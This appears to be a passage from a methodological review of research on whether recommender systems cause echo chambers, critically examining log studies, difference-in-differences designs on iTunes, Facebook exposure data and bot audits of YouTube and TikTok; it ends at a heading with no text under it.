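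European law lets users obtain their own records, and *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) invited 1,590 TikTok users to request theirs and donate them. TikTok's viewing history lists each video's address and the time it started, and researchers infer from those times how long someone watched. Because TikTok plays videos without users choosing each one, this history is closer to a record of exposure than a list of likes is. But it doesn't show how the user reached a video, so a recommended clip looks the same as one the user searched for.

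The samples are far smaller than Facebook's 376 million, and the catalogues are very large. If two people each watch 10,000 videos at random from a billion, they will have 0.1 videos in common on average. Popular videos raise that number, but most pairs of volunteers will still have watched few of the same videos, whatever their politics. Grouping the videos by content avoids this problem. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) sorted TikTok videos into 100 clusters, 88 of which had a recognisable topic, such as make-up tutorials or product reviews. One cluster contained clips from talk shows and newsrooms, but its description doesn't distinguish left from right. Clusters of this kind can show that a user's viewing has narrowed, but they can't show that users have split into camps.

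Wang, Liu and Yoshida (2025), in *Understanding Toxic Interaction Across User and Video Clusters in Social Video Platforms*, clustered users and videos in a study of a controversial reality show on the Chinese video site Bilibili, where viewers can post comments below a video or send short messages that cross the screen as it plays. The data contained 204,756 messages from 19,184 active users on 581 videos. K-means, an algorithm that divides data into a number of groups set by the analyst, produced nine clusters of users and eight of videos. The clusters' silhouette scores were about 0.35, which indicates some separation, but not sharp separation.

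The video clusters averaged from about 14,000 to 321,000 views per video, but their average toxicity ranged only from 0.12 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither toxicity nor sentiment differed significantly between clusters. Wang and colleagues nevertheless highlight that the most-viewed cluster had the highest toxicity, which is weak support for their advice that platforms should intervene when such videos grow quickly. Fans and critics of the show may also have argued under the same videos, which would place them in the same cluster and make the hostility occur within clusters rather than between them.

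### What a log can establish

| Study | Record | How the groups arose | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | Likes and comments on news pages | Modularity algorithm | Five largest examined |
| Bessi and colleagues | Activity on selected posts and videos | Labels set in advance | 2 |
| Waller and Anderson | Comments in subreddits | Position on a left–right scale | 5 bands |
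| Yang and colleagues | Visits to news sites | No grouping, only audience overlap | None |
| Grossetti and colleagues | Follower links | Louvain | 105 with over 100 users |
| Wang and colleagues | Comments and on-screen messages | K-means | 9 of users, 8 of videos |

Most of these groups come from data on engagement or follower links rather than viewing, and the two can differ greatly. If a feed shows someone equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing posts and she likes only the left-wing ones, her likes will look completely segregated even though her exposure was balanced. Records of likes also omit people who read without liking or commenting.

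Within these limits, a log can show that clusters exist and how large they are relative to a stated population. The 93.6% figure for Facebook covers only people who engaged with science or conspiracy pages, so it cannot be used to estimate how many Facebook users did so. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) used donated data from 2012 to 2023 and found that political content made up 18% of what users could have seen, while lifestyle and entertainment were most of the rest. Two people in opposed political clusters may therefore have most of what they see in common. The paper also found political discussion in spaces devoted to other topics, so an analyst who keeps only political pages will miss some of it.

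Logs that span several years can show whether a cluster has grown, as long as its definition and the counting method stay fixed. But they don't record what users would have watched under another feed. Researchers have tried to address this gap by comparing platforms and looking at changes over time.

### When platforms with different feeds show the same camps

Bessi and colleagues argued that because the same videos produced camps on both Facebook and YouTube, the camps formed "irrespective of the online social network and thus of the algorithm". At the time, Facebook favoured posts from friends with whom a user interacted often, and YouTube favoured videos that led to long viewing sessions. Their argument is that if two different rules lead to the same result, the cause must be what the platforms have in common, which is their users.

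But both platforms also used ranking models that learned from past engagement what to show next. In the earlier example, the cookery viewer's share of cooking videos rose from 60% to 77% in two weeks. It would rise in the same way on any two platforms that matched their feeds to her previous viewing, so comparing them would suggest that the ranking made no difference, even though it caused the whole increase.

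The observed numbers do not establish the size of the effect. One-sided users made up roughly 94% of the sample on Facebook and 88% on YouTube. Those figures are consistent with 88% of users choosing one side under any feed and Facebook's ranking adding six points, but also with only 60% doing so and the rankings adding 34 points on Facebook and 28 on YouTube. The results were also less alike than the argument requires, since the share of users who were not one-sided was nearly twice as high on YouTube (12.2%) as on Facebook (6.4%).

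The samples also overlapped by design. The YouTube videos were the ones that the chosen Facebook pages had linked to, so some of the people commenting on YouTube probably arrived from Facebook. If Facebook had already sorted them into groups, the same groups would appear in the YouTube data.

As further evidence, Bessi and colleagues offered a statistical model that used people's first 50 comments to predict whether they would end up in one of the camps. After training on one platform, it worked fairly well on the other. Some of this success follows from arithmetic, because a person who makes exactly 100 comments and ends up more than 95% one-sided can have made at most four on the other side, so the first 50 must already have been at least 92% one-sided. The model was much worse at recognising people who kept switching: after training on YouTube, it identified only 41% of those on Facebook.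 Users plausibly settle down in similar ways on both sites, but the prediction would work whether the cause was their own tastes or a feed.

Reddit in those years makes a better comparison, as it had almost no personalised feed. Waller and Anderson chose it partly because it had made little use of personalised recommendations throughout its history. The separation they found there shows that political clusters can form without strong personalisation, but personalisation could still add to the separation on other platforms. Reddit is also organised around named groups that people join, unlike YouTube, so its design may do some of the sorting that a ranking model does elsewhere. Measuring what ranking adds would require comparing similar people on a common scale, using material that both platforms carry.

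When the same user is tested on several platforms, differences between the platforms are more informative than similarities. *PersonaAct* (2026) ran automated accounts with fixed personalities on three Chinese video apps, then reversed their tastes and scored how easily each account escaped its established content. One persona scored 0.27 on Bilibili but 0.11 on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The other persona's scores were closer, at 0.34 and 0.29. A persona's own tastes can't explain a gap between apps, but the apps' ranking models or catalogues might. Two personas are too few to show what is typical, but the result counts against the claim that the platform makes no difference.

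### When separation grows over time

Clusters can drift apart, or an extreme one can grow, on a platform with little personalisation, as happened on Reddit. From 2012 to 2015, the average political comment there was between 1.08 and 1.28 standard deviations from the centre of the partisan scale. This rose to 1.86 in November 2016, the month of the US presidential election. The share of political activity in far-left and far-right subreddits rose from 2.8% in January 2015 to 24.8% in November 2016. An analyst who saw the same trends on YouTube would probably blame the algorithm, because recommenders learn more about their users each year.

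Waller and Anderson had the full commenting history of every account, so they could separate the rise in polarisation due to existing users from the rise due to newcomers. People who first commented on politics in 2016 made only 38% of that year's political comments, but if they had been only as polarised as the previous year's average, the rise would have been less than half as large. The entire increase was on the right. Existing users also became more polarised, and they did so at the same time whether they had joined recently or years before, which suggests they were responding to outside events.

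Comparing long-time users with newcomers is a more specific test than looking at the overall trend. If a feed gradually pushes people towards an extreme, those who have used it longer should be more extreme. On Reddit, users' polarisation was unrelated to how long they had been active. Finding such a relation on a platform with a personalised feed would be some evidence of the feed's influence, but people also settle into habits by themselves, and those who dislike what they are shown may leave.

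Sometimes even the direction of the trend is uncertain. Yang and colleagues found that audience overlap rose between 2014 and 2018 when they counted visits from both computers and mobile devices, but fell when they counted only computers. People were moving their reading to phones, so researchers who counted only computers could mistake this shift for fragmentation. *Evaluating the scale, growth, and origins of right-wing echo chambers on YouTube* reported a "small but growing" far-right echo chamber. A revised version instead described far-right viewers as a small and stable share of news consumers, and found steady growth in the audience for "anti-woke" channels, which oppose progressive politics.

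Surveying users doesn't settle the direction either. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) includes a survey of 1,000 American TikTok users. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers when asked whether their feed as a whole had shifted towards one party, but Republicans were more likely to mention an increase in content favouring their own side when asked about political content in particular.

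A flat trend doesn't rule out an effect of the ranking model. YouTube was recommending videos long before the browsing records began in 2016, so an effect that had already reached its full size would appear constant in those records. The feed that Davidson and Ye simulated would produce a flat trend like this, because it had no further effect on users who were already polarised.

The argument is stronger when the feed changes on a known date, because consumption should then change around the same time. In 2018, Meta altered Facebook's ranking to favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". According to *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, the update dramatically increased the share of political content by reducing the visibility of other posts. A sudden shift is harder to attribute to slowly changing tastes, but the US midterm elections also took place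 in 2018, and a comparison group that kept the old ranking would help to separate their effect from the update's. The finding also concerns the amount of politics in the feed, and left-wing and right-wing users could both have seen more of it without their sources becoming any more different.

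## Comparing recommended with self-chosen consumption

Some logs record more than what people consumed, such as when someone installed a recommender, which suggestions they took, whether a song came from a search or an automatic playlist, or which posts a feed held back. Researchers use these details to estimate, without changing anyone's feed, how much of the clustering comes from recommendations. Each estimate needs a substitute for the counterfactual (what the same users would have consumed under a different feed), and that substitute may be inaccurate.

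### Before and after joining a recommender

Fleder and colleagues studied an iTunes add-on that recommended music. The add-on copied each user's library history when it was installed, so the researchers could see which songs people had added before it recommended anything. They compared 1,794 people who joined in March 2007 with 858 controls who joined from May onwards. The controls' histories showed what similar people added during the same months without the recommender.

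In the network of users linked by shared artists, density among the joiners rose from 23% of possible links in January and February to 46% in March and April. Among the controls it stayed at 19%. A method called difference-in-differences combines the four figures:

effect = (joiners after − joiners before) − (controls after − controls before)

This gives (46 − 23) − (19 − 19) = 23 percentage points. Subtracting the controls' change removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as the release of a hit album. The method assumes that without the recommender, density would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

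The joiners therefore came to have more in common, which is the opposite of what critics of recommenders feared. But they also added about 51% more songs than before, and people who add more songs share more artists by chance, even if their tastes don't change. Suppose everyone picks artists at random from a list of 100. Two people who pick five artists each have a 23% chance of sharing at least one, and two people who pick eight each have a 50% chance.

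To remove this volume effect, Fleder and colleagues drew a random sample of the joiners' later additions, equal in number to their earlier ones, and rebuilt the network from the sample. Averaged over 1,000 such draws, density rose only from 23% to 27%. *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?* (Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues, 2014), a journal version, matched 858 joiners to the 858 controls on past behaviour and found a larger rise.

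| Version and data | Joiners, before and after | Controls, before and after | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, all songs | 23% → 46% | 19% → 19% | 23 |
| 2011, equal volume | 23% → 27% | 12% → 13% | 4 |
| 2014, all songs | 24% → 46% | 20% → 20% | 23 |
| 2014, equal volume | 24% → 35% | 19% → 20% | 10 |

The 2011 correction probably removed too much. It sampled with replacement, so the same song could be drawn twice, and the sample contained fewer different songs than its size suggests. This alone seems to have cut the controls' density from 19% to 12%. Fleder and colleagues resampled the joiners' later songs but not their earlier ones, which made the rise look smaller. The 2014 correction hardly changed the controls' density, so its estimate of 10 points is more credible. On that estimate, a little under half of the extra overlap came from a change in what people chose, and the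 rest from volume.

The average could rise even if users were splitting, with similar listeners growing closer and dissimilar ones further apart. Because Fleder and colleagues distrusted any count of clusters, they compared the network distance between every pair of users before and after. Among the joiners, 36.9% of pairs moved closer and 9.2% moved further apart. Among the controls, the figures were 20.1% and 20.2%, which shows how much movement to expect by chance. Pairs that started far apart moved closer, and so did pairs that started near each other.

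But this check can miss a split, because two people count as neighbours if they share just one artist, even when each has hundreds. By the end, about 97% of the joiners' pairs were within two steps of each other, so distances could not differ much.

Hosanagar and colleagues also ran a more direct test. They sorted the listeners in each group into five clusters by their January and February additions, kept those clusters fixed, and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between people's music. With volume equalised, the distance between joiners in different clusters fell by 0.0029 more than it did for controls. The distance within clusters changed by almost the same amount for joiners and controls. So the shift in what people chose brought listeners with different tastes closer together.

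Before the volume correction, average similarity across all pairs of joiners rose from 0.0097 to 0.0158, or by about 60%. Among the controls, it rose from 0.0081 to 0.0090. These numbers are small because two random listeners have almost nothing in common.

### Why people joined when they did

The main threat to the result, as Fleder and colleagues conceded, is that people chose when to install the recommender. A new interest in music could lead someone both to install it and to buy more songs.

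Hosanagar and colleagues tested for this in two ways. Between January and February, before anyone had joined, overlap among future joiners changed no differently from overlap among controls, so a slow drift in taste is unlikely. They then split the controls by joining date. Those who joined in May grew more alike in May and June, while those who waited until July or August did not. Because the change followed the date of joining, a lasting difference between the groups is an unlikely explanation. But neither test can rule out a sudden burst of interest, since that would also coincide with joining in every group.

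About half of the joiners uninstalled the add-on before the study ended, and the main results exclude them. To estimate the effect on everyone who tried it, Hosanagar and colleagues replaced half of the joiners with controls, as if the people who left had returned to their old habits. The effect on density fell from 23 points to 11, or from 10 to 4 when volume was equalised. On the cosine measure, the equal-volume effect was no longer statistically significant.

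The design of the add-on also limits what the study implies for modern feeds. It listed the six artists most similar to the one playing, so everyone who played the same artist saw the same suggestions, which naturally leads to shared purchases. A feed that scores each item separately for each user has no built-in tendency to produce common choices, although it may learn one from what is popular.

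### Shoppers who follow recommendations and shoppers who ignore them

On most platforms, nobody can avoid the recommender, so there are no late joiners to serve as controls. *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems* (Ge, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) instead compares people who responded to recommendations with people who didn't. It uses 2019 logs from the Chinese shopping site Taobao, which include the items that the site recommended. "Followers" clicked something on at least 80% of the recommendation pages they saw, and "ignorers" did so on at most 20%.

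Ge and colleagues represented each shopper by the average position of the items they clicked, on a map where items with similar customers lie close together. They did this separately for each shopper's first and last 100 clicks over three months. They grouped the shoppers into clusters and used two scores to measure how the clusters changed.

The Calinski–Harabasz index compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them, so a higher score means more separate clusters. When users were kept in their starting clusters, the score fell by an average of 48.4 among those who followed recommendations and 51.0 among those who ignored them. Ge and colleagues took the smaller fall as a sign that recommendations had reinforced the followers' interests.

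That conclusion depends on the number of clusters. Ge and colleagues used the number that suited each group best, 24 for followers and 20 for ignorers, and averaged over a range around each. The fall shrinks as the number of clusters grows, so using more clusters for followers made their fall look smaller by comparison. With 20 clusters in both groups, the score fell by 52.2 among followers and 50.7 among ignorers. The followers' fall was larger at all seven numbers of clusters that the two ranges share. For purchases, which group had the larger fall depends on the number of clusters.

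The second score, the adjusted Rand index, measures how well the clusters at the end match those at the start, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. For clicks, it averaged 0.099 among followers and 0.077 among ignorers, and followers still scored higher when both groups had the same number of clusters. For purchases, the averages were almost equal. The click scores are some evidence that followers' browsing changed less. But both groups' scores are close to zero, so most shoppers were clustered with different people within three months, whether or not they followed recommendations.

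The items recommended to followers also became less varied, although the average distance between them fell by only 0.6%. This distance hardly changed for ignorers. Ge and colleagues concluded that narrower recommendations had strengthened the followers' interests.

Ge and colleagues' comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way if neither had clicked on recommendations. This is doubtful, because a shopper with steady tastes is easier to predict. The site would show that person more appealing items, the person would click more often, and Ge and colleagues would count them as a follower. Steady tastes would then explain both the clicking and the stable clusters. Ge and colleagues could have kept the classification separate from the outcome by classifying people on their behaviour in January and February, months they discarded. But people with steady tastes would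 still have been more likely to become followers.

Ge and colleagues took the idea of comparing these groups from a 2014 study of the film site MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues, in which following recommendations was associated with a smaller loss of variety. Both results could be right, because the two sites offer different things and use different recommenders. The types of people who follow recommendations may also differ.

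### Plays that users chose for themselves

Comparing the same person's recommended and self-chosen consumption avoids some of the problems of comparing different people. Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues (2021), in *Follow the guides*, did this with a year of listening by 8,639 paying subscribers to the music service Deezer in France. They divided about 51 million plays from 2019 by how the listener had reached the song:

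- Organic plays came from searches, favourites and the listener's own playlists (79%).
- Algorithmic plays came from automatic selections such as Deezer's personalised mix (14%).
- Editorial plays came from playlists that Deezer's staff had compiled (7%).

Algorithms led listeners to less popular artists than editors did. The 73 most popular artists accounted for a quarter of all plays. Algorithmic recommendations supplied 9% of these artists' plays and 15% to 18% of plays in the less popular groups. Editors supplied 8% of plays for the top artists and 5% for the least popular ones. An auditor who combined the two kinds of recommendation would miss this difference.

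Villermet and colleagues also sorted the listeners into four classes by how they used the service. In the largest class, with 5,381 people, a typical member chose about 94% of plays unaided. These listeners repeated songs the most, with different songs making up only about 28% of their plays, compared with 38% to 41% in the other classes. However, the division into four classes was a convenience. Listeners varied continuously from heavy to light use of recommendations, so other clustering methods generally found a single group.

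None of these figures measures how much listeners have in common. A recommender that favours obscure artists need not reduce overlap, even though hits are what most people share. In the iTunes study, joiners spread their additions over more artists and still gained overlap with each other. A more direct test would be to build one network from organic plays and another from recommended plays by the same people, equalise the number of plays, and compare the two. The Yandex log that Ploshkin and colleagues released has the field needed for this test.

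Such a test would use organic plays to estimate what people would choose without a recommender, although earlier recommendations also influence organic plays. Villermet and colleagues acknowledge that a listener may discover a song through an algorithm and then add it to a playlist. If the listener then plays it 20 times, the log will record one algorithmic play and 20 organic ones. The algorithm may also recommend songs that the listener had already found unaided. Both effects make the two kinds of listening look more alike, so a small difference between them doesn't prove that recommendations have little influence. Classifying every play by how the listener first found the song would help, but no log includes what the listener heard before logging began.

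People also use different modes for different purposes. Villermet and colleagues found that each class of listeners tended to repeat songs in its main mode and explore more in the others. Someone who plays favourite songs while working and turns on the automatic mix to hear something new will appear to explore because of the algorithm, even though they already wanted to explore.

In *Algorithmic Distortion of Informational Landscapes*, Roth (2019) asks whether an algorithm "reads our mind", by helping people reach what they already wanted, or "changes our mind". The baseline is behaviour with no algorithmic selection or with random selection. Searches don't provide this baseline, because the search engine completes queries and ranks results. Roth's distinction also shows why the share of recommended plays is a poor measure of influence. Recommendations supplied almost half of the listens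 in the Yandex log, but if people would have played most of those songs anyway, the effect on clustering could be small.

### What friends shared, what the feed showed and what people clicked

A platform that records what its feed shows each user can compare the items the feed could have shown, the items it did show, and the items users clicked. If ranking contributes to segregation, groups should differ more in the items they were shown than in the items they could have been shown. A further increase in the difference among clicked items would reflect users' choices.

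From July 2014 to January 2015, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, followed 10.1 million American users who stated their politics in their profiles. They scored each news story by the average politics of the people who shared it, and called a story cross-cutting if it came from the side opposite the user's. Ranking made cross-cutting stories less likely to appear than stories from the user's own side, by 8% for liberals and 5% for conservatives. Once a story appeared, liberals were 6% less likely to click it if it was cross-cutting, and conservatives were 17% less likely.

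The first two rows of the table below are published figures. The last two apply the published percentages to those figures, assuming for simplicity that all other stories came from the user's own side.

| Cross-cutting share of news stories | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 24% | 35% |
| Shown in the feed | about 23% | about 34% |
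| Clicked | about 21% | about 30% |

Bakshy and colleagues, all of whom worked for Facebook, concluded that individual choices limited exposure to opposing views more than algorithms did. For liberals, the choice of friends had a far larger effect than ranking or clicking. If friendships are set aside, clicking had a larger effect than ranking for conservatives, but ranking had a slightly larger effect for liberals. A summary that the journal published with the paper gives reductions of 15% for ranking and 70% for clicking, which don't match the figures in the paper.

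Attributing the change between the first two stages to ranking requires assuming that the recommender did not influence which stories were available. But Facebook also recommends friends, pages and groups, so an algorithm may already have shaped that pool. Groups of users also differ in the stories available to them. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, political content made up about 14% of what Hispanic users could have seen, compared with around 20% for white and Asian users. These differences persisted throughout the ten years of data.

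Ranking and choice are also hard to separate because each can affect the other over time. If a conservative ignores liberal stories for a year and the feed stops showing them, the comparison attributes their absence to the ranking, even though the pattern began with the user. It can also attribute a user's reluctance to click on liberal stories to choice when a year of one-sided recommendations caused it. The stages show where opposing views disappear on a given day, but the cause may be earlier behavior by the user or the feed.

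The pool of stories shared by friends does not show what another feed would have displayed. Users in the 2015 study saw only about a quarter of the news stories their friends shared. A chronological feed would also leave out most of these stories, and it would favour friends who post often. Measuring the effect of switching feeds requires a randomised experiment.

In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with aggregated data on 208 million American users around the 2020 election. Their segregation index is 0 if liberals and conservatives use the same sources in the same proportions and 1 if they share none. They reported that segregation was high, and that it was higher in what users saw than in what they could have seen, and higher still in what they engaged with.

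Messing (2023) pointed out in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that the first of those increases, the rise in segregation after ranking, appeared when the researchers grouped stories by website but not when they treated each story separately. Messing co-wrote the 2015 study and formerly worked at Facebook, so he had a stake in the question, but he based his argument on the new paper's own results.

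An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose half of the links available to each side lead to YouTube, where liberals and conservatives watch entirely different videos, and the other half lead to sites that only one side reads. The index is 0.5 when counted by website, because both sides visit YouTube, but 1 when counted by story. If ranking then removes the YouTube links, the index by website rises to 1, even though the two sides had no stories in common before. Messing suggests something like this may have happened, with links to mixed sites ranked lower.

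The results by story better show whether people see the same things, and González-Bailón and colleagues warn that grouping by website understates segregation. Opposite effects can still average out to no change. According to Messing, ranking slightly increased segregation for stories shared by users and pages and reduced it for stories shared in groups. He also notes that liberals seemed to see far more cross-cutting content than in the 2015 study, and conservatives less, so the older figures no longer describe Facebook.

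*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) cites related evidence from a search engine rather than a recommender feed. Robertson and colleagues found that people chose to engage with more partisan news than Google Search showed them.

### Removing the feedback by calculation

Few outsiders can get exposure records, so some researchers try to calculate what a log would look like without recommendations. This is possible if the analyst knows how the feedback works. The cookery viewer in the earlier example had a feed that copied her previous week's viewing, and her odds of choosing cookery reached 27 to 8 in the third week. An analyst who knew this rule could take the cube root of 27/8 and recover her original odds of 3 to 2, or 60%. An analyst who wrongly thought she was in her second week would take the square root and get 65%.

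Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, apply this idea to a whole table of users' ratings. They treat the observed ratings as true preferences plus ratings that the recommender induced. "True" here means free of the recommender's influence, so it still includes the effects of friends and advertising. Since any single rating could have come from either source, they need strong assumptions to separate the two:

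- The recommender suggests items similar to those a user has already rated.
- Users accept suggestions with a fixed probability, α.
- Recommendations leave each user's average rating, and the overall size of each item's ratings, roughly unchanged.
- Each further round of feedback matters less than the one before, and the total effect stays limited.

The method then splits the table into independent patterns of taste, such as a tendency to rate horror films high and romances low. Each pattern has a strength, known as its singular value. After the ratings have been put on a common scale, the model implies that

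observed strength = true strength / (1 − α × true strength²)

With α = 1, a pattern with a true strength of 0.1 hardly changes, while one of 0.6 appears as 0.94 and one of 0.9 appears as 4.7. Feedback therefore exaggerates the strongest patterns most, and the analyst corrects for this by solving the equation for the true strengths.

This is a problem for community detection, because users cluster when they share strong patterns. The equation shrinks these patterns whether they came from a recommender or from a million people who like horror films. An analyst who measured clustering before and after the correction could conclude that the recommender had caused much of it, even though the correction's assumptions determined the size of the reduction.

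Sinha and colleagues tested the method on data from sites where they knew whether a recommender was in use. To estimate the share of ratings that a recommender had affected, they looked for ratings that the correction changed unusually. The shares were 4% and 5% for two collections of joke ratings from a site without a recommender, 27% for Netflix, which had one, and between 28% and 38% for three MovieLens datasets. The method can therefore distinguish some sites with recommenders from some without.

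The absolute figures are less reliable. An experimental music site scored 15% when listeners could see how often others had downloaded each song, but 11% when they couldn't and no recommender was running. Sinha and colleagues also set α to 1 for all the real data instead of estimating it, because that value separated affected from unaffected ratings most clearly. Their scores can suggest which dataset has more feedback, but not how much of a community would remain without it.

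Pisani and colleagues fitted a more flexible model to Italian retweets. It estimates the strength of the feed's influence from the data instead of fixing it in advance, but it too has to infer what users saw.

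## Automated accounts that follow or ignore recommendations

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers create user profiles, program them to imitate people, and record what the feed shows them. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, list as advantages that the platform doesn't have to cooperate and that the auditor controls what each account does. If two accounts differ only in the videos they have watched, any difference between their feeds beyond random variation is caused by those videos. But the auditor has to guess how people behave. Some platforms may also recognise the accounts and treat them differently, and most platforms forbid such accounts.

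### What the feed offers

The simplest bots have no viewing history. In *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), bots opened the French "National News" section of YouTube in a browser without cookies during the 2022 presidential campaign, picked a random video, and let autoplay choose the next four. This shows what YouTube recommends to a new user. An auditor needs accounts with different histories to test whether YouTube recommends different videos to different people.

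For *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 bots. Each bot watched 100 videos from one of five political positions, for 30 seconds per video. It then recorded its homepage and followed "up next" recommendations for 20 videos. The first homepage video was very left for 58% of the very-left bots and very right for 65.5% of the very-right bots.

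The average slant of same-side videos hardly changed along the trail. On a scale from −1 to 1, it went from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right bots and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left ones. A preprint of the audit, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues' *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), called the recommendations "increasingly radical", but the published version describes these shifts as small. The share of recommendations from conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic channels rose from 1.2% to 2.5% by the tenth video, and 36% of bots encountered at least one. A 2% chance at each of 20 steps would produce at least one such video in a third of trails, so the 36% figure is consistent with these recommendations being rare.

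Audits of YouTube disagree about which political side its recommendations favour. Haroon and colleagues found signs of a right-wing bias, whereas *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, which used 360 bots with their own accounts, reports the reverse. Neither result shows whether the recommender moves users apart, since it could move everyone in the same direction and leave the gap between them unchanged.

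*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 323 completed week-long runs with automated accounts. Partisan accounts watched up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos on the first day, then watched the "For You" feed for six days. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more from the other side, mostly attacks on Democrats. The first-day videos may have differed in more than party, because eight of the twelve Democratic sources were office holders, while the Republican sources were more often independent creators.

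Between April and November, the feeds of both groups became more one-sided. Ibrahim and colleagues opened new accounts every week, so no account had more than a week of history, and a feed gradually pushing its users apart can't explain the trend. It must have come from something else that changed, such as the supply of videos, the behaviour of other users or the ranking model itself.

### Why people don't take what the feed offers

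Haroon and colleagues used bots that accepted every recommendation, and they acknowledge that they don't know what real users click. Records of real viewing suggest that people behave very differently from the bots. The preprint cites a study by Chen and colleagues of 915 people's browsing histories. About 9% of them had viewed something on an extreme channel, but when people followed a recommendation, it led to such a channel less than 1% of the time.

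Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, ask how a recommender can favour extreme content without driving users to watch it. They simulated 600 users and 600 videos on five topics, from far left to far right. The videos at the extremes appealed mainly to a small group of users. In each round, a collaborative filter showed a user 20 new videos based on what the ten most similar users had watched.

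In the first simulation, users picked at random from the 20 recommended videos, much as a scripted bot does. For those who started with one far-right video, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 rounds. In the second simulation, users were more likely to pick videos that appealed to them, and no starting group watched more extreme content than its members would have chosen from the whole catalogue without a recommender.

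The same feed can produce both results. Suppose it recommends 20 videos, 4 of them extreme. A bot that picks at random chooses an extreme video 20% of the time. A viewer who is ten times as likely to choose any one of the other 16 videos as any one of the extreme ones chooses an extreme video 4/(4 + 160), or about 2.4%, of the time.

The effect depends on how niche the videos are, not on their politics, so videos about Japanese carpentry could produce it too. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their model to an existence proof, since it shows that one reasonable setting can reproduce both findings and they did not test others. The simulated users' tastes are also fixed, so the model can't show whether months of such recommendations would change what people like.

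### Bots that replay a real person's history

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used real viewing histories instead of invented playlists. Their data came from a panel of 87,988 American desktop users between October 2021 and December 2022. They divided the records of active YouTube viewers into histories of 120 videos and selected 125 of these, which they call focal users. Of the 125, 32 were almost entirely centrist and 93 contained substantial far-right viewing. Far-right histories made up about 1% of the sample, so a random draw of 125 would have included one or two.

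For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same evidence about all four. They then watched another 60 under different rules:

- The control bot continued with the videos that the real person had watched.
- The "up next" bot always took the first video in the sidebar.
- The "random sidebar" bot picked from the top 30 videos in the sidebar.
- The "random homepage" bot picked from the top 15 on the homepage.

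YouTube can respond differently to identical accounts, so Hosseinmardi and colleagues repeated the experiment an average of 2.6 times per history. This produced 1,304 trajectories of 120 videos each. They gave each channel a partisan score, based partly on Waller and Anderson's map of Reddit. The scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.08, and the researchers counted scores above 0.16 as far right.

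For centrist histories, the four bots watched similarly non-partisan videos. For far-right histories, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the control bot, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. Tests with far-left histories gave similar results. Hosseinmardi and colleagues call this gap the user's preference:

preference = partisan score of the control bot's videos − partisan score of the recommendation-following bot's videos

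If the control bot averages 0.20 and the "up next" bot 0.08, the gap of 0.12 is the person's preference. The researchers interpret this as the person wanting more partisan videos than YouTube would have served unprompted. Each additional far-right video in the first 60 raised the gap for the "up next" bot by about 0.003, so 30 more would raise it by 0.09, slightly more than one standard deviation. But the regression explained only 3% to 7% of the variation in the gap, so a person's history only weakly predicts the gap at any one video.

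In a second experiment, bots watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist person's history. Far-right videos largely disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, but the homepage still showed a few after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the change on the homepage but not in the sidebar. Viewers can therefore move away from a partisan feed by changing what they watch.

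### What the subtraction leaves in

The control bot replays what a real person watched on YouTube, including some videos that YouTube had recommended. Suppose a man's viewing would have an average partisanship score of 0.10 on a version of the site without recommendations. Years of recommendations have raised his average to 0.20, and a bot that starts from his history and then blindly follows recommendations averages 0.15. Subtracting the bot's average from his gives a preference of 0.05 and makes the recommender look like a moderating influence, even though it has doubled the partisanship of his viewing.

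The experiment shows that a heavy partisan viewer who stopped choosing videos and accepted whatever YouTube offered would see less partisan videos. This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube leads passive viewers to the extremes, but weaker evidence that recommendations play no part in what active viewers find. None of the four bots shows what the heavy partisan viewer would have watched without a recommender.

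People can also use recommendations selectively. If 6 of the 30 videos in the sidebar are far right, a bot that picks at random chooses one of them 20% of the time, whereas an enthusiast may watch only those. The subtraction then attributes the whole difference to preference, even though all of the enthusiast's videos came from the sidebar. A bot that picks at random therefore overstates how much extreme content an average viewer would watch and understates how much an enthusiast would.

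The delay between the viewing data and the experiment adds some doubt. The bots ran in early 2023, so the control bots replayed viewers' choices from 2021 and 2022, while the others chose from YouTube's recommendations months later. The panel data also covered the 2022 midterm elections, when viewers may have watched more politics than usual. Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge the delay and limit their conclusions to YouTube after its 2019 algorithm change.

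Their results conflict less with Haroon and colleagues' audit than the two abstracts suggest. In that audit, the first homepage recommendation was a very-right video for 65.5% of very-right bots and 24.1% of centrist ones. But the very-right bots had watched only very-right videos. YouTube therefore separates partisans from centrists, but its recommendations to partisans are more moderate than what they already watch.

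### Letting a language model decide

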